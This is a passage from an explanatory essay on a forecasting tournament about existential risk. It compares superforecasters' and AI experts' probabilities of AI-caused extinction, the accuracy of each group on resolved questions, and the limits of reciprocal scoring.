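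Karger recalls some exchanges that made no progress, in which an expert would cite the probabilities in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. The format may partly explain this. Participants commenting on the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* said that they argued in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. But the smaller project on AI risk, in which Karger says people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, also produced very little agreement.

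### Who took part, and how the question was put

Neither group was a random sample. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, quoting its report, say that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long been concerned about extinction. The commenters also note that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Losing that many people can change a group's median even if those who remain keep the same forecasts.

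Selection may also have worked the other way. Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to take part. Three superforecasters told him they declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters usually are.

The form of the question may matter even more than the choice of people. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, and their median was 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. The organisers then showed these people a list of unlikely events with known probabilities, such as being killed by lightning, and asked again. The medians fell to one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and one in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

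For AI, that is a 600,000-fold fall, far larger than most of the distortions from payment considered so far. The fall doesn't show that the lower number is better. When the organisers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest figure left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. Karger says the organisers hadn't yet tried this on superforecasters or experts, who are more used to small probabilities and might be less affected.

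### Accuracy on the first questions to resolve

By the autumn of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the existing trend.

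The equal averages hide differences between subjects. Experts gave higher probabilities to the AI progress that occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

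These four results probably all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than most people expected. Counted as one result, they favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of between two and four. If they were independent, the factor would be about 65, the product of the four ratios. On climate technology, the superforecasters did better. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50.

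Accurate forecasts of AI progress would also settle only part of the argument about extinction. Hadshar reports a survey taken after the tournament that asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high.

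The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless on extinction. Before the questions resolved, Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median short-term forecasts hardly differed. The outcomes therefore can't show which group forecasts better. Thirty-eight questions also give only a rough measure of each person's skill, which would make any real correlation look weaker.

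The two camps may disagree mainly about timing. In the smaller project on AI risk, the sceptics and the worried participants both saw about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The set included extinction as well as disasters that killed half of humanity and left the survivors much worse off. These figures suggest that many sceptics expect the danger to come later, in which case we would learn little about who is right from a decade without such a disaster.

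### What the disagreement means for scoring against other people

Rational participants with a common prior should have ended up much closer together, so Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call the lack of movement puzzling. They find it less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views and faced little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. Participants who were strongly worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

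The price in a self-resolving market on AI-caused extinction would therefore depend heavily on who was invited to trade. It might settle near 0.38% if all the traders were superforecasters and near 3% if they were all AI experts. If the last trader was equally likely to come from either group, and traders from each group reported that group's median, an earlier trader should report about 1.7%.

Reciprocal scores don't show which group's forecasts to trust. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction caused by AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, although that fifth included only five experts. Hadshar says there is evidence that people with high reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-term questions, which would be a reason to trust them more. But superforecasters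 scored better only because they were better at predicting one another, and the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts together, so they may simply know what their colleagues think.

People with low estimates could also score well without special insight. Suppose everybody guesses that the superforecasters' median lies halfway between their own estimate of the risk and the actual median of 0.38%. Someone who believes the risk is 20% guesses 10.2%, which is almost ten points too high, while someone who believes it is 0.5% guesses 0.44% and is almost exactly right. The second person scores better even if the real risk is 20%.

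The resolved questions also show that the two groups can make the same mistake. Both thought the AI results were unlikely, and both expected hydrogen to be cheaper than it was. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised a superforecaster who correctly forecast $7.50 for hydrogen, because the experts' median was $3.50.

### What would settle the question of skill

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ from others in their views about extinction. It has also announced a panel that will record experts' predictions of AI progress over time. If the best forecasters over these longer periods consistently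 gave higher or lower probabilities of extinction than the rest, that would be some reason to move towards their view.

Questions about rare events that people would survive could come closer to testing the dispute between experts and superforecasters. Suppose researchers found 100 independent questions on which experts typically said 3% and superforecasters 0.38%. If the experts were right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance of none happening would be 5%. If the superforecasters were right, that chance would be 68%. Two or three events would be strong evidence for the experts. If none happened, the result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 14. Applying the result to extinction would still require assuming that each group misjudges extinction in the same way as it misjudges other rare events.
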